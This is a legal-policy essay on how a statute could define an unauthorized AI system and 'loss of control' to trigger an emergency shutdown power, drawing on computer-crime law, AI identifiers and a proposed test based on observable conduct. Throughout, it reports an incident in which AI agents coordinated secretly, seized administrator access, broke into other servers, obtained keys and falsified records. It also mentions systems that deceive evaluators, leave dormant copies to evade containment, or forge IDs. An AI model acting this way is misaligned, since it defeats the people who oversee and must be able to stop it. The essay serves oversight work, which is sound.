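A first draft might read: *an AI system is unauthorized if it acts against the instructions of the developer or operator entitled to direct it.* To prove this, an official needs the instructions and a record of what the system did. The developer or operator usually holds both, so the official can act quickly only if that company reports the problem or gives her access.

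Read literally, the definition covers ordinary software faults. A coding assistant that edits a file its user told it to leave alone has disobeyed, but that doesn't call for a government department to step in. The definition also causes problems when instructions conflict. If a developer forbids medical advice and a hospital asks for it, the system must disobey one of them.

A definition based on the operator's instructions misses harmful conduct that the operator ordered or never thought to forbid. For example, an agent told to cut a factory's electricity bill might tamper with the supplier's billing records, which its instructions may never have mentioned. The drafter could refer instead to what the operator would have wanted, but then the official would have to guess at the operator's intentions.

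### Entering a computer without its owner's permission

Under the second meaning, *an AI system is unauthorized if it runs on, enters or alters a computer, or part of one, that the owner has not opened to it.* The evidence is the owner's access logs and its statement that it never let the system in. This is a great advantage in an emergency because the owner can often supply both before anyone knows where the system came from. Hugging Face, for example, knew it had an intruder several days before it knew whose it was.

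American law already has a test of this kind. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by deliberately using a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". It covers practically every computer connected to the internet, including machines abroad whose use affects American commerce.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) settled much of what the second phrase means. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to search a police database for a license plate in a sting arranged by the FBI. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA.

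The majority treated access as a gate that is either up or down. An outside hacker enters a computer without permission, while an inside hacker may use the computer but enters a file, folder or database that is off limits to him. Van Buren did neither, because he was allowed to use the database and his improper reason for searching it did not change that.

The same distinction applies to AI agents. Suppose a company lets an agent read customer records so that it can answer complaints. If the agent opens the payroll folder, it has accessed files that were off limits to it. If it sends the customer records to a competitor, it has misused access it already had, which is not "exceeding authorized access" under *Van Buren*. OpenAI's agents did both: they misused the package store, which they had permission to use, by leaving notes for one another there, and on June 26 they took administrator control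 of it without permission.

In dissent, Justice Thomas compared misuse to a valet taking a car for a joyride when he was only allowed to park it. This fits much of the danger from AI agents, because companies deliberately give them wide access, and an agent that goes wrong can do a lot of harm without breaking in anywhere. But the majority's concern about breadth also applies to a trigger. The majority pointed out that the government's reading would make it a crime for an employee to read the news on a work computer. If a trigger covered every breach of a usage policy, an office agent could set it off by booking its user's vacation.

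The CFAA also addresses misuse more narrowly, through a separate offense of knowingly transmitting a program or command and so intentionally causing damage without authorization. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and the offense does not depend on how the person gained access. Under a trigger drafted this way, an agent with valid access would meet the trigger if it wiped a database, but not if it merely broke a usage policy. An agent that only copied secrets would not meet it either, because the originals would be intact.

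The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether access is unauthorized only when someone gets past a technical barrier, such as a password, or also when they violate a contract or policy. A technical barrier is the better test for a trigger, because an official can often tell from a log whether a system got past one. If terms of service counted, website operators would help decide which systems the government may stop.

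### Whose access it is when an agent acts

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to apply the CFAA to an AI agent with almost no earlier cases as guidance. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the assistant did so without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March. Cooley's earlier note, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), interpreted that ruling as suggesting that a user's consent may not be enough once the website has expressly revoked permission.

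On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court left that ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

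The decision is a problem for any trigger that requires a violation of the CFAA. The statute applies to "whoever" intentionally commits a prohibited act. If an agent is only a tool and no user directed it to break in, there may be nobody who accessed the computer in the legal sense. At the June hearing, one judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. An official should not have to answer that question during an attack, so the trigger should describe what the system did to the machine, without requiring proof that anyone committed a crime.

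The court did not decide whether the access was unauthorized, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not rule out a case in which a developer controls an agent closely enough to be the one accessing the computer. It therefore remains unsettled whether a website can overrule its own account holders. The trigger should treat an account holder's permission as enough for that account. Otherwise, a commercial dispute about online shopping could activate the authority to act against a rogue AI. Amazon would keep its ordinary remedies, since the court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

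The owner's-permission test could also wrongly catch programs that collect public web pages, although Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ v. LinkedIn* decision treats scraping public data as outside the ban on access "without authorization". Security testers are harder to protect, because a tester's agent may follow a link from a client's network into that of a supplier who never agreed to the security test. The owner's-permission test also misses a dangerous system that stays on its operator's own machines or on servers that someone is paying for.

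### Having no accountable operator

Under the third meaning, which comes closest to the everyday idea of a runaway machine, *an AI system is unauthorized if no identifiable person or organization is both entitled to direct it and legally answerable for it.* An official would have to prove that no such person or organization exists. In practice, she would ask the host, the developer and whoever pays the bills, and show that nobody had claimed the system within a fixed time.

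This definition depends on how much the official knows. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have appeared to have no operator until OpenAI traced them. A harmless agent could look the same if a student runs it under a pseudonym, or if it belongs to a small firm whose only engineer is on a plane. The definition also excludes every rogue system with a known owner, even if the owner can no longer stop it.

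AI systems with no legally responsible person are probably rarer than systems whose responsible person is hard to find. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that AI systems are legal objects wherever the law has ruled on their status, and that the law normally traces an object's effects back to a person. The official's difficulty is identifying that person in time.

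### Having no license or registration

Under the fourth meaning, *an AI system is unauthorized if the law requires systems of its kind to register and it has no valid registration.* This is the easiest meaning to check, because an official can look the system up in the register. Congress would first have to create that register, since Executive Order 14409 expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

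This definition would cover a company that filed its form late, and could cover many agents that employees have set up without telling anyone. Blycha, Myint and colleagues believe that most organizations now have unapproved AI agents in use, though they give no figures (*Law at the Speed of AI*, November 2026). The definition would miss a registered system that later went rogue. OpenAI would presumably have registered its agents if the law had required it, and the registration would have stayed valid while the agents broke into Hugging Face.

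A missing registration is therefore a poor definition of a rogue system. It may still be useful evidence that something is wrong.

### How an identifier would give an official something to check

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which for a chatbot roughly means one conversation with one user. The ID would contain a unique string of characters and include or link to information about the instance, such as who runs it, what tests it has passed and whether it has caused earlier incidents. The company running the system could sign the ID digitally so that anyone receiving it could check where it came from.

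In one of their examples, an agent that makes recommendations across many websites malfunctions and floods discussion forums with spam. Each website could already cancel the access token it had issued to the agent, but the agent could still move to another site. If the agent had the same ID on every site, the websites could all report it to the company running it, which could shut it down. An official could use the same information to address a shutdown order. IDs could also link an agent to any copies or helpers it creates, so the official would be less likely to stop the original and leave the others running. A user could avoid some of these links, for example by pasting an old agent's inputs into a new one.

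Existing technical protocols can show that an AI agent exists and that someone gave it permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that permission was legally valid. Blycha and colleagues call this the "legal attribution gap". Their proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would record each AI system in a register as a legal object tied to one or more identified persons. Each system would have machine-readable legal terms attached, and software would check each action against those terms and the law in force at that moment.

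Such a register would let the official check within seconds whether anyone is responsible for the agent. If the agent showed a valid entry, she would know whom to call. If it showed no entry, or a revoked one, she would have a reason to look more closely.

A missing ID is a stronger reason for suspicion when fewer lawful agents lack one. Suppose a million lawful agents and 100 rogue ones use a payment network, and none of the rogue agents has an ID. If 95% of the lawful agents have one, 50,000 do not, and an agent without an ID has about a 0.2% chance of being rogue. If all but 100 of the lawful agents have one, the chance rises to 50%. These invented numbers show why a missing ID would be very weak evidence in the first years of a voluntary scheme.

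The two proposals also differ on agents without credentials. Blycha and colleagues argue that organizations should admit only registered agents. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments and want services to remain open to agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how fast those agents can act. Chan and colleagues' more cautious approach seems right for now, because the register does not yet exist and Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and empirical testing among the open questions. ID requirements could begin where Chan and colleagues think IDs would be most useful, such as for large financial transactions and services that let an agent contact people.

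### Forged credentials and lawful agents without any

Chan and colleagues describe three ways to fake an agent's ID. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, invent one and attribute it to a reputable company, or attach a real company's ID to the attacker's own agent. Encryption and digital signatures help against the first two, while preventing the third requires a secure link between the ID and what the agent sends. These measures help little if the attacker steals the signing key, which is a realistic risk, since OpenAI's agents got at the company's own stored keys in July.

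Users could also lend their IDs to others. A stolen or borrowed ID might make a rogue agent look legitimate or lead an official to shut down an innocent company's system. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that IDs should probably not be the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation. Under a legal trigger, a valid ID should never protect a system that is visibly breaking into a computer, and a missing ID should never be enough to justify a stop.

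Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous. A journalist might want to use an agent to search public records about a powerful official without the official learning of it. The ID need not contain the journalist's name, but the company that issued it may keep a list connecting IDs to accounts. Chan and colleagues note that hackers could steal such a list and that an overreaching government could demand it. A register built to find rogue systems could then also be used to identify the people who use legitimate ones.

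Open-weight models raise a different problem, because users can run them on their own machines with no company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modeled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites security certificates. Hobbyists could then keep using services that require IDs. But if anyone can get an ID in a minute, including criminals, the ID proves little about who is responsible. A register that verified identities would be more informative but would burden the many lawful users who have no compliance department.

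Foreign systems would need mutual recognition of registrations. A Brazilian company's purchasing agent may be legal at home but unregistered in the United States when it orders parts from a supplier in Ohio. If American officials accepted foreign registers, they would depend on foreign governments to keep them honestly, and a hostile government could register its own attack agents under the name of a respectable business.

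### Three cases

The table applies each meaning to three systems that an official might want to stop.

| Case | Against instructions | Without owner's permission | No accountable operator | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal gang runs copied model weights | Yes, if the developer's instructions count | Not on rented servers, but yes on victims' machines | Depends on the meaning of "accountable" | Yes, unless the gang has a false or stolen ID |
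| A foreign state's agent is inside a utility | No | Yes, if it broke in | No, though the state may deny involvement | Probably, unless a front company registered it |
| An agent does lawful paid work after its owner vanishes | No | No | Yes | Not until the registration lapses |

Suppose thieves copy a company's model weights, rent servers under a false name and use the model to break into small businesses. The model does what they ask, so whether it acts against instructions depends on the word "entitled" in the first definition. The developer has the right to direct the model, and the thieves don't. Without that word, the thieves would count as the operator and their commands would authorize everything the model did.

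The owner's-permission test avoids this argument once the agent enters a victim's computer. Before then, the gang is a paying customer of the server company, and an official would need some other ground to act, such as the theft itself. Any order would have to go to the host, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not provide for that. Authorities could also pursue the human criminals. *Amazon v. Perplexity* would not prevent this, because people who use a tool to break into a computer are accessing it themselves.

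A foreign intelligence service sends an AI agent into the control network of an American water company. The agent is under the service's control and follows its orders exactly, so the first and third meanings are useless here. An official could not prove that the agent lacked an accountable operator, because it has one. The owner's-permission test works well because the water company can state that it never let the agent in, and nobody has to establish which country sent it.

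A trigger limited to unauthorized entry works less well if the agent uses a maintenance contractor's password. A stolen password does not give the thief permission, but the company's log may show only a normal login, so officials would have to look for signs such as an unfamiliar location or unusual commands. If the contractor is secretly working for the foreign state, the access is authorized and the case looks more like Van Buren's. The official would then have to wait until the agent opened something closed to the contractor. With the damage test added, she could also act once the agent corrupted the settings that control water treatment. That may be too late, which is a good argument for letting utilities ask for help on a lower showing when the response stays on their own machines.

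Action on the foreign server that sends the agent its commands would need separate legal authority. The CFAA exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. This exemption keeps such activity from violating the CFAA but does not authorize it. It also may not cover CISA, whose main job is civilian network defense. A statute that gives CISA power to take direct action should state plainly that the CFAA does not prohibit that action.

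**The vanished owner.** A woman sets up an agent that translates documents for customers, collects their payments and pays for its own server. She then disappears. For months the agent keeps following her last instructions and paying for its server, and its customers are happy. Only the third meaning of "unauthorized" covers this agent, although it is the least dangerous of the three systems.

The agent is still a worry, because nobody will be there to correct it if it begins leaking confidential documents. But an official does not need emergency power over a translation service that is working properly, and an immediate shutdown would harm customers waiting for their documents. If the owner has died, her heirs may also have a claim to the agent and its earnings, even if they don't know it exists.

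A slower legal procedure would suit this case better. Alexander and colleagues describe actions *in rem*, in which a court takes authority over property because its owner is absent or unknown. The ruling binds everyone with an interest in the property. *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) is an early American example. A court could likewise publish a notice, wait for someone to claim the agent, and then appoint a caretaker or order an orderly shutdown. If the agent broke into another computer in the meantime, an official could act at once under the owner's-permission test.

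## What "autonomous" and "loss of control" can mean

The translation agent whose owner vanished is autonomous in the everyday sense, but an official has no urgent reason to stop it. "Autonomous" is therefore a weak condition for emergency action. It is also ambiguous, since it could mean that no person approves each step, that the system chooses its own goals, or that nobody can intervene.

If "autonomous" means only that no person approves each step, it covers a thermostat. An outside official would also struggle to verify that no one is approving the steps. A burst of commands at four in the morning suggests that no human is approving them, but a criminal gang could pay someone to approve commands all night. If "autonomous" means that the system chooses its own goals, the official has to find out what those goals are, which is harder still. If it means that nobody can intervene, it means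 the same thing as "loss of control". Britain's NC12 avoids the problem by covering a compromise whether or not the AI system acted autonomously, and an American drafter could do the same.

### How the definitions of loss of control differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), a consensus report by a large group of experts, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), instead required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". An official can say at once whether she sees a path, but her answer depends partly on how well her agency has prepared, so an agency with no plan would find loss of control more often than one with a good plan. The 2026 wording avoids this problem,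 but nobody can be sure how costly regaining control will be until someone has tried.

Both editions describe extreme scenarios. The 2026 edition, published in February before the Hugging Face break-in, found that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. The break-in would probably not have met that edition's definition, because OpenAI could stop its agents once it decided to. A statute that borrowed the definition would therefore probably have given an official no power to act in July.

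Somani and colleagues define loss of control as situations where human oversight fails to "adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The word "potentially" lets an official act before a catastrophe occurs, but people can disagree about whether oversight is adequate. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board in June and saw no need to stop the run. Another engineer could have concluded from the same facts that oversight had already failed.

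The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has more practical wording. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it concerns humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An operator can check this by sending a command and watching what happens. But the wording also covers a company whose off switch has a bug, even if its model only sorts photographs. It is also unclear how the wording applies to open-weight models, because anyone running a copy can shut that copy down but nobody can shut down all of them. Such breadth does less harm in the code, which asks developers to assess and reduce risks, than it would in a legal trigger.

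*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes a still broader definition from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The definition lists seven alternatives, including breaking rules that human designers set, operating beyond the scope they intended and pursuing goals they did not intend. A long list makes sense in that bill because the Department of Energy would use it to evaluate how likely such scenarios are. The AI Kill Switch Act uses similar wording for emergency orders, and wording that broad could allow an order to switch off a working product.

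A drafter cannot leave "loss of control" undefined and expect a court to find a settled meaning elsewhere. Stix and colleagues found that in other safety-critical industries the phrase can refer to an aircraft leaving its flight path, a car leaving the driver's intended course, or a stranger gaining access to personal data.

### Degrees and causes

Stix and colleagues at the safety organization Apollo Research propose three degrees of loss of control. They rate scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

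- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The line between Deviation and Bounded comes from the economic threshold that the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use to identify national-level events. Stix and colleagues plotted 12 scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence. They warn that none of the boundaries is exact.

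These degrees could help a legislature decide how strong the response to each level should be. They are of little use to an official early in an incident, because she cannot tell a Deviation from a Bounded event until someone has added up the damage. Persistence is even harder to assess, since she can find out how hard a system is to stop only by trying to stop it. If a statute made persistence a condition, she would have to try to stop the system before she had the legal authority to order it stopped.

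*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the 2026 international definition and divides the "extremely costly" cases by cause. Loss of control is adversarial when a system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental when the cause is structural. For example, many agents might compete for money or electricity so quickly that they exhaust the supply before a person can step in. For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed in advance that operators can reset quickly, like the halts on a stock exchange. For adversarial cases, he recommends escalating measures authorized by officials, because an intelligent opponent will adapt to each one. These start with closer monitoring and isolation of the system and end, in the worst case, with shutting down power and other critical infrastructure.

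This is a sensible way to choose a response, but the official would have to know the cause first. The Hugging Face attack looks partly accidental, because the agents coordinated through a channel that nobody had planned, and partly adversarial, because agents broke through barriers and some falsified records. Gruetzemacher accepts that cases can overlap, and he leaves detection and verification outside his framework. He suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than milder ones, which is probably true, but partly because they have done more damage by the time anyone looks.

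The table gives rough estimates of how soon an official could apply each definition.

| Definition | What she would have to establish | When she could do so |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Nobody controls the system, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Usually after attempts to regain control have failed |
| Somani and colleagues | Oversight is inadequate and the consequences could be catastrophic | Within hours or days, with expert advice |
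| EU code of practice | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Within minutes, if the operator cooperates |
| Stix and colleagues' three degrees | How much damage the event does and how hard it is to interrupt | Mostly in hindsight |
| Gruetzemacher's two causes | Whether the system is undermining control intentionally | After an investigation |

### Testing for goals and hidden intentions

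A legislature could set aside these definitions and write a test based on the system's goals, capabilities or actions, or on the harm it causes.

A test of goals is hard to apply, although it could cover a system that has a dangerous goal but may behave well until it has an opportunity to act on it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a fictional AI research assistant that is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it and can recognize when they are testing it. The assistant sometimes tries to hack its own data center, but these attempts seem unmotivated, and it otherwise behaves like a helpful assistant. The evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. Officials could argue for weeks about whether this system met a goal test, but under a conduct test they would only have to establish that it had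 tried to hack the data center.

More testing may not settle the question either, because models may behave differently in testing environments, as Somani and colleagues warn. Better access doesn't make the answer quick. Wijk and colleagues worked inside OpenAI, but their report on what the agents seemed to be pursuing came out about six weeks after the break-in. An official with only the victim's logs would have known much less.

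A goal test would also miss some dangerous systems. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which they think might occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem (how to give AI systems the goals that people intend). If a corrupted file makes a scheduling agent bring down a hospital's network by flooding it with requests, the agent may still have exactly the goal its operator gave it.

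Concealment, which the AI Kill Switch Act also covers, is slightly easier to test for than intention. An official may be able to detect a hidden action by comparing the system's own log with the records of the network it used. But to show that a system hid an intention, she would first have to prove it had one. A system's goals are more useful to consider when officials decide whether to let it restart. By then investigators have time to ask why it behaved as it did, and the reason affects how likely it is to do so again.

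### Testing for capabilities

The government can apply a capability test before anything goes wrong. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, included one in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The definition, printed in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), covered broadly trained models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The models had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to do these things, and the developer's safeguards did not exempt it.

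Executive Order 14409, the voluntary scheme of June 2026, also has a capability test. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, and participating developers may ask whether a model they are working on is likely to qualify.

Such a list would save an official time in an emergency, but it would not show whether anything was wrong. A model that could deceive its overseers may serve millions of customers without ever doing so. If capability were enough to trigger a stop, the official could switch off every leading model on the day the law took effect. Capability is a better test of which companies must prepare for an emergency, for instance by maintaining a working off switch. A secret benchmark is also much harder to defend when the scheme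 is not voluntary, because a company that faces a compulsory shutdown should be able to find out whether the law covers its model.

A system's permissions may be a better guide to the risk of losing control of it than its capabilities. Stix and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on where an AI system operates, what tools it can use and what permissions it has, because researchers do not yet understand well how capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. A less capable agent that can open the valves at a waterworks may deserve more attention than a more capable one that can only draft letters. Officials can also check permissions fairly quickly, because somebody had to grant them.

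### Testing for harm

Courts are used to deciding whether people died or lost money, so a harm test is easy to defend afterward. But measuring harm takes time. OpenAI's agents spread across several Hugging Face clusters within hours, and nobody could have produced a reliable estimate of the damage in that time.

Waiting can also make the system harder to stop. Gruetzemacher warns that a system under containment might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices and start again when officials relax their measures. By the time the damage reaches $100 million, one shutdown order may no longer be enough. NC12 avoids some of this delay because its test is whether catastrophe is reasonably likely, though the minister must then make a forecast. Harm is more useful for deciding how drastic the response should be. A threat to a city's water supply justifies more disruption than a threat to a company's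 website.

### A test based on observable conduct

A conduct test describes acts that leave evidence and that legitimate systems rarely need to perform. A drafter could start with four:

1. The system continues to operate after someone entitled to stop it has sent a valid stop instruction and a reasonable time has passed.
2. It copies itself, or the model it runs on, to a computer whose owner has not agreed to this.
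3. It acquires and uses a password, key or other credential that nobody entitled to issue it has given it.
4. It disables a monitoring or shutdown mechanism without authorization, or falsifies the records on which such a mechanism relies.

The stop instruction matters most because it gives an official a quick way to find out whether control has failed. She asks the operator to send it and watches whether the system stops. If the system keeps running, she does not need to know whether it is resisting or the off switch is broken, because somebody has to stop it either way. The statute would need to allow time for a safe shutdown. An agent running a chemical plant may need twenty minutes to close valves in the right order, and the operator could register that period with the government beforehand. If the operator is unknown, nobody can send a valid instruction, and the official must rely on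 one of the other acts.

The copying test needs the condition about the owner's agreement because cloud companies routinely copy models when demand rises. This condition does not cover an agent that makes forbidden copies across its own operator's machines. But that operator can still send a stop instruction, and if any copy ignores it, the system meets the first condition.

The word "uses" protects security scanners, which look for exposed passwords so that someone can change them, and office agents that come across a password in an old email. An official who had known when OpenAI's agents first found Hugging Face credentials would have lost about a day by waiting for the agents to use them. That delay seems acceptable to spare legitimate tools, particularly if the operator must report the discovery at once.

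The trigger needs a narrow definition of falsified records because small falsifications may be common, judging by the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. If every false entry counted, an official could probably stop any large group of agents at any time. The narrower wording covers an agent that deletes the log its monitor reads, but not one that falsely claims to have checked its arithmetic.

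These four acts do not cover an agent that wipes a database with its own valid login. Covering that case would require the separate damage test borrowed from the CFAA. The list also misses the accidental cases that Gruetzemacher describes. If a thousand purchasing agents follow their instructions and together drain a market of cash, none of them has disobeyed, copied itself or stolen a password, and a stop instruction would work if someone sent it in time. A numerical circuit breaker suits these cases better, because a machine can measure prices or electricity use without anyone having to decide who is at fault.

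### Whether the statute needs to mention AI

None of the four acts requires artificial intelligence. A conventional worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself, copies itself without permission and may also steal passwords. If the drafter wants to exclude worms, she needs a definition of AI that distinguishes them from agents.

The U.S. Code defines artificial intelligence in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which Congress enacted with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The definition covers software and machines that "can" work toward "human-defined objectives" by predicting, recommending or deciding something that affects a physical or virtual environment. Under the definition, AI systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options.

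Suppose a worm scans a network, picks out the machines with a certain flaw and copies itself to them. A person defined its objective, and choosing which machines to attack is arguably a decision that influences a virtual environment. But if the worm only follows a fixed checklist, it probably does not abstract anything into a model. A more elaborate worm that maps the network and ranks its targets might meet the definition. If it also sends its map to a commercial language model to choose the next target, the combination almost certainly does. In all three cases, a victim may see only the same unwanted logins in the first hour.

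The phrase "human-defined objectives" causes a different problem. A company could argue that the statute's definition of AI no longer covers an agent once it pursues a goal no human gave it, which is just when it has gone rogue. The better reading is that "can" describes an ability, which the agent keeps even when it pursues other goals. Still, nobody should have to argue this point during an emergency, and a new statute could omit the phrase.

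If the trigger did not mention AI, the official would not have to answer these questions, and a criminal could not escape the law by claiming that his agent is only a clever script. But a power meant for rogue AI would then cover all self-spreading software and much ordinary hacking. Investigators already pursue these through the courts, as they did in the Coreflood case, and Congress might reasonably refuse to let an official act without a judge's approval in every such case.

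Whether a system is an AI matters more for the response than for the trigger. A company that hosts a model can cut off an agent that depends on that model, but a conventional worm has no developer who can switch it off. An agent may also try another route when defenders block the first, while a simple worm repeats the method its author wrote. The drafter could therefore describe the forbidden conduct without mentioning AI, and use the term only when listing the companies that must keep an off switch and obey shutdown orders. Those companies would know before any emergency that the law applied to them.

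### What Executive Order 14434 could change

A new definition may soon affect any statute that relies on 9401(3). On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term has the same meaning as the old one under 9401(3), except where the law provides otherwise, and that the order changes no statute and places no duties on private companies.

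The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send the president proposed legislative language defining super intelligence in federal law. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the proposal must assess whether this definition should modify or replace the existing definition of AI, and identify related amendments to other statutes.

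The 60 days ended on November 28, and no proposal had appeared in public by December 4. Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not say whether the proposal will be public, so Kratsios may still have met the deadline. At the end of November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details, and such a rule would not change 9401(3).

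Only Congress can change the statutory definition. If it defined super intelligence as AI that outperforms people, which is roughly what the word means in the safety literature, a trigger using that definition would exclude a less capable agent that had stolen a hospital's passwords. The official would also have to prove a system's capability before stopping it. A broader definition might cover more conventional software, including some worms. The best revision for a drafter would drop only "human-defined objectives", though nothing public suggests that the White House is considering this.

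A new federal definition could also differ from those in state law. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) warns that federal terminology may begin to diverge from the terms in state laws and international standards. A developer might then have to report an incident to California even though the federal trigger did not cover the system involved.

A drafter who wants to use 9401(3) should therefore copy the words she needs into the new statute instead of citing the section. If she only cites it, Congress could amend the section in a bill about research grants and so change which systems an official may stop.

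## Narrow and broad classes of threat

After settling the definitions, a drafter has to choose the trigger's threat class, which is the category of systems or conduct it covers. The four acts in the conduct test make a narrow class, because each is something specific that an official can look for. A broad class might cover any AI system that seriously endangers the public. An official could use it against a threat that nobody had foreseen, but also against a product she disliked.

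### Rules and standards

The choice between narrow and broad classes of threat resembles the older choice in law between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because the legislature settles its content in advance. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court works out what it requires after the event. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) argued that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later.

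A rule is more worthwhile the more often people need it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a detailed rule on rogue AI costs $2 million more to write than a standard, but each official decision under the standard costs $50,000 more in experts and lawyers. The rule would recover its extra cost after 40 decisions. Real emergencies may be so rare that officials would take decades to make that many, which seems to favor a standard.

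Developers also use the trigger, since each has to work out whether its products fall within the class. If a vague class made 500 companies each spend an extra $20,000 a year on advice, the same rule would pay for itself in about ten weeks. Kaplow adds that conduct is more likely to match a rule when people can find out cheaply how it applies to what they plan to do. A company that knows an unauthorized copy will trigger a shutdown can design its agents not to make one, but it can do much less to comply with a ban on "serious danger".

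Time also matters more than money in an emergency. OpenAI's agents spread through several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours, and officials could easily spend half that time discussing what a standard meant.

Rules are usually criticized for covering both too much and too little. Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from whether the legislature settles its content in advance. Congress could write a forty-page rule with an exception for every kind of safety test, and it would probably lead to fewer mistakes than a one-line rule. But the official would have to read it during an emergency. If the official must act instantly, the drafter has to accept a simple rule and choose the one whose mistakes do the least harm.

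### How numerical thresholds go wrong

Numerical thresholds are among the simplest rules. The AI Kill Switch Act uses $100 million of computing power, $500 million of revenue and, for one kind of incident, ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Each of the dollar figures will include some cases it should exclude and miss others it should include.

A computing threshold measures how much computing was used to build a model, not what the model is doing. A weather-forecasting model built with a lot of computing could exceed the threshold even though it can only forecast the weather, while an agent built with little computing would fall below it even if it had a stolen password to a hospital's network.

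A revenue threshold can also exclude a company when it is least able to control its agents. Because the bill uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company that lost most of its customers in 2028 would drop out of the class in 2029, when it might have a skeleton staff and many old agents still running.

A faulty scheduling agent could do $100 million in damage to airlines in one morning by delaying flights, even if they could switch it off at any time. An agent that stole the design of a dangerous virus might cause no measurable loss until someone built the virus. The bill also doesn't specify whether separate losses count together toward the threshold. If one model carried out 300 thefts of $400,000 each, the total would be $120 million, but no single theft would come close to the threshold.

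Moving a threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. One reason to leave company size out of an emergency trigger altogether is that, if the trigger already requires specific misconduct, a size threshold can only exempt systems that have misbehaved. A size threshold protects small firms that cannot afford to fight a mistaken order, but a right to compensation would protect them without leaving their rogue agents running. Size is a better way to decide which companies must pay to install and test an off switch.

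### Three statutes from national security law

Congress has defined classes of threat in three different ways. The *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001) followed the September 11 attacks. Section 1642 of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) deals with foreign attacks in cyberspace. *Designation of foreign terrorist organizations*, 8 U.S.C. 1189, lets the Secretary of State put groups on a list.

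| | 2001 authorization | Section 1642 | Terrorist designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can belong | Nations, organizations or persons | Russia, China, North Korea and Iran | Foreign organizations |
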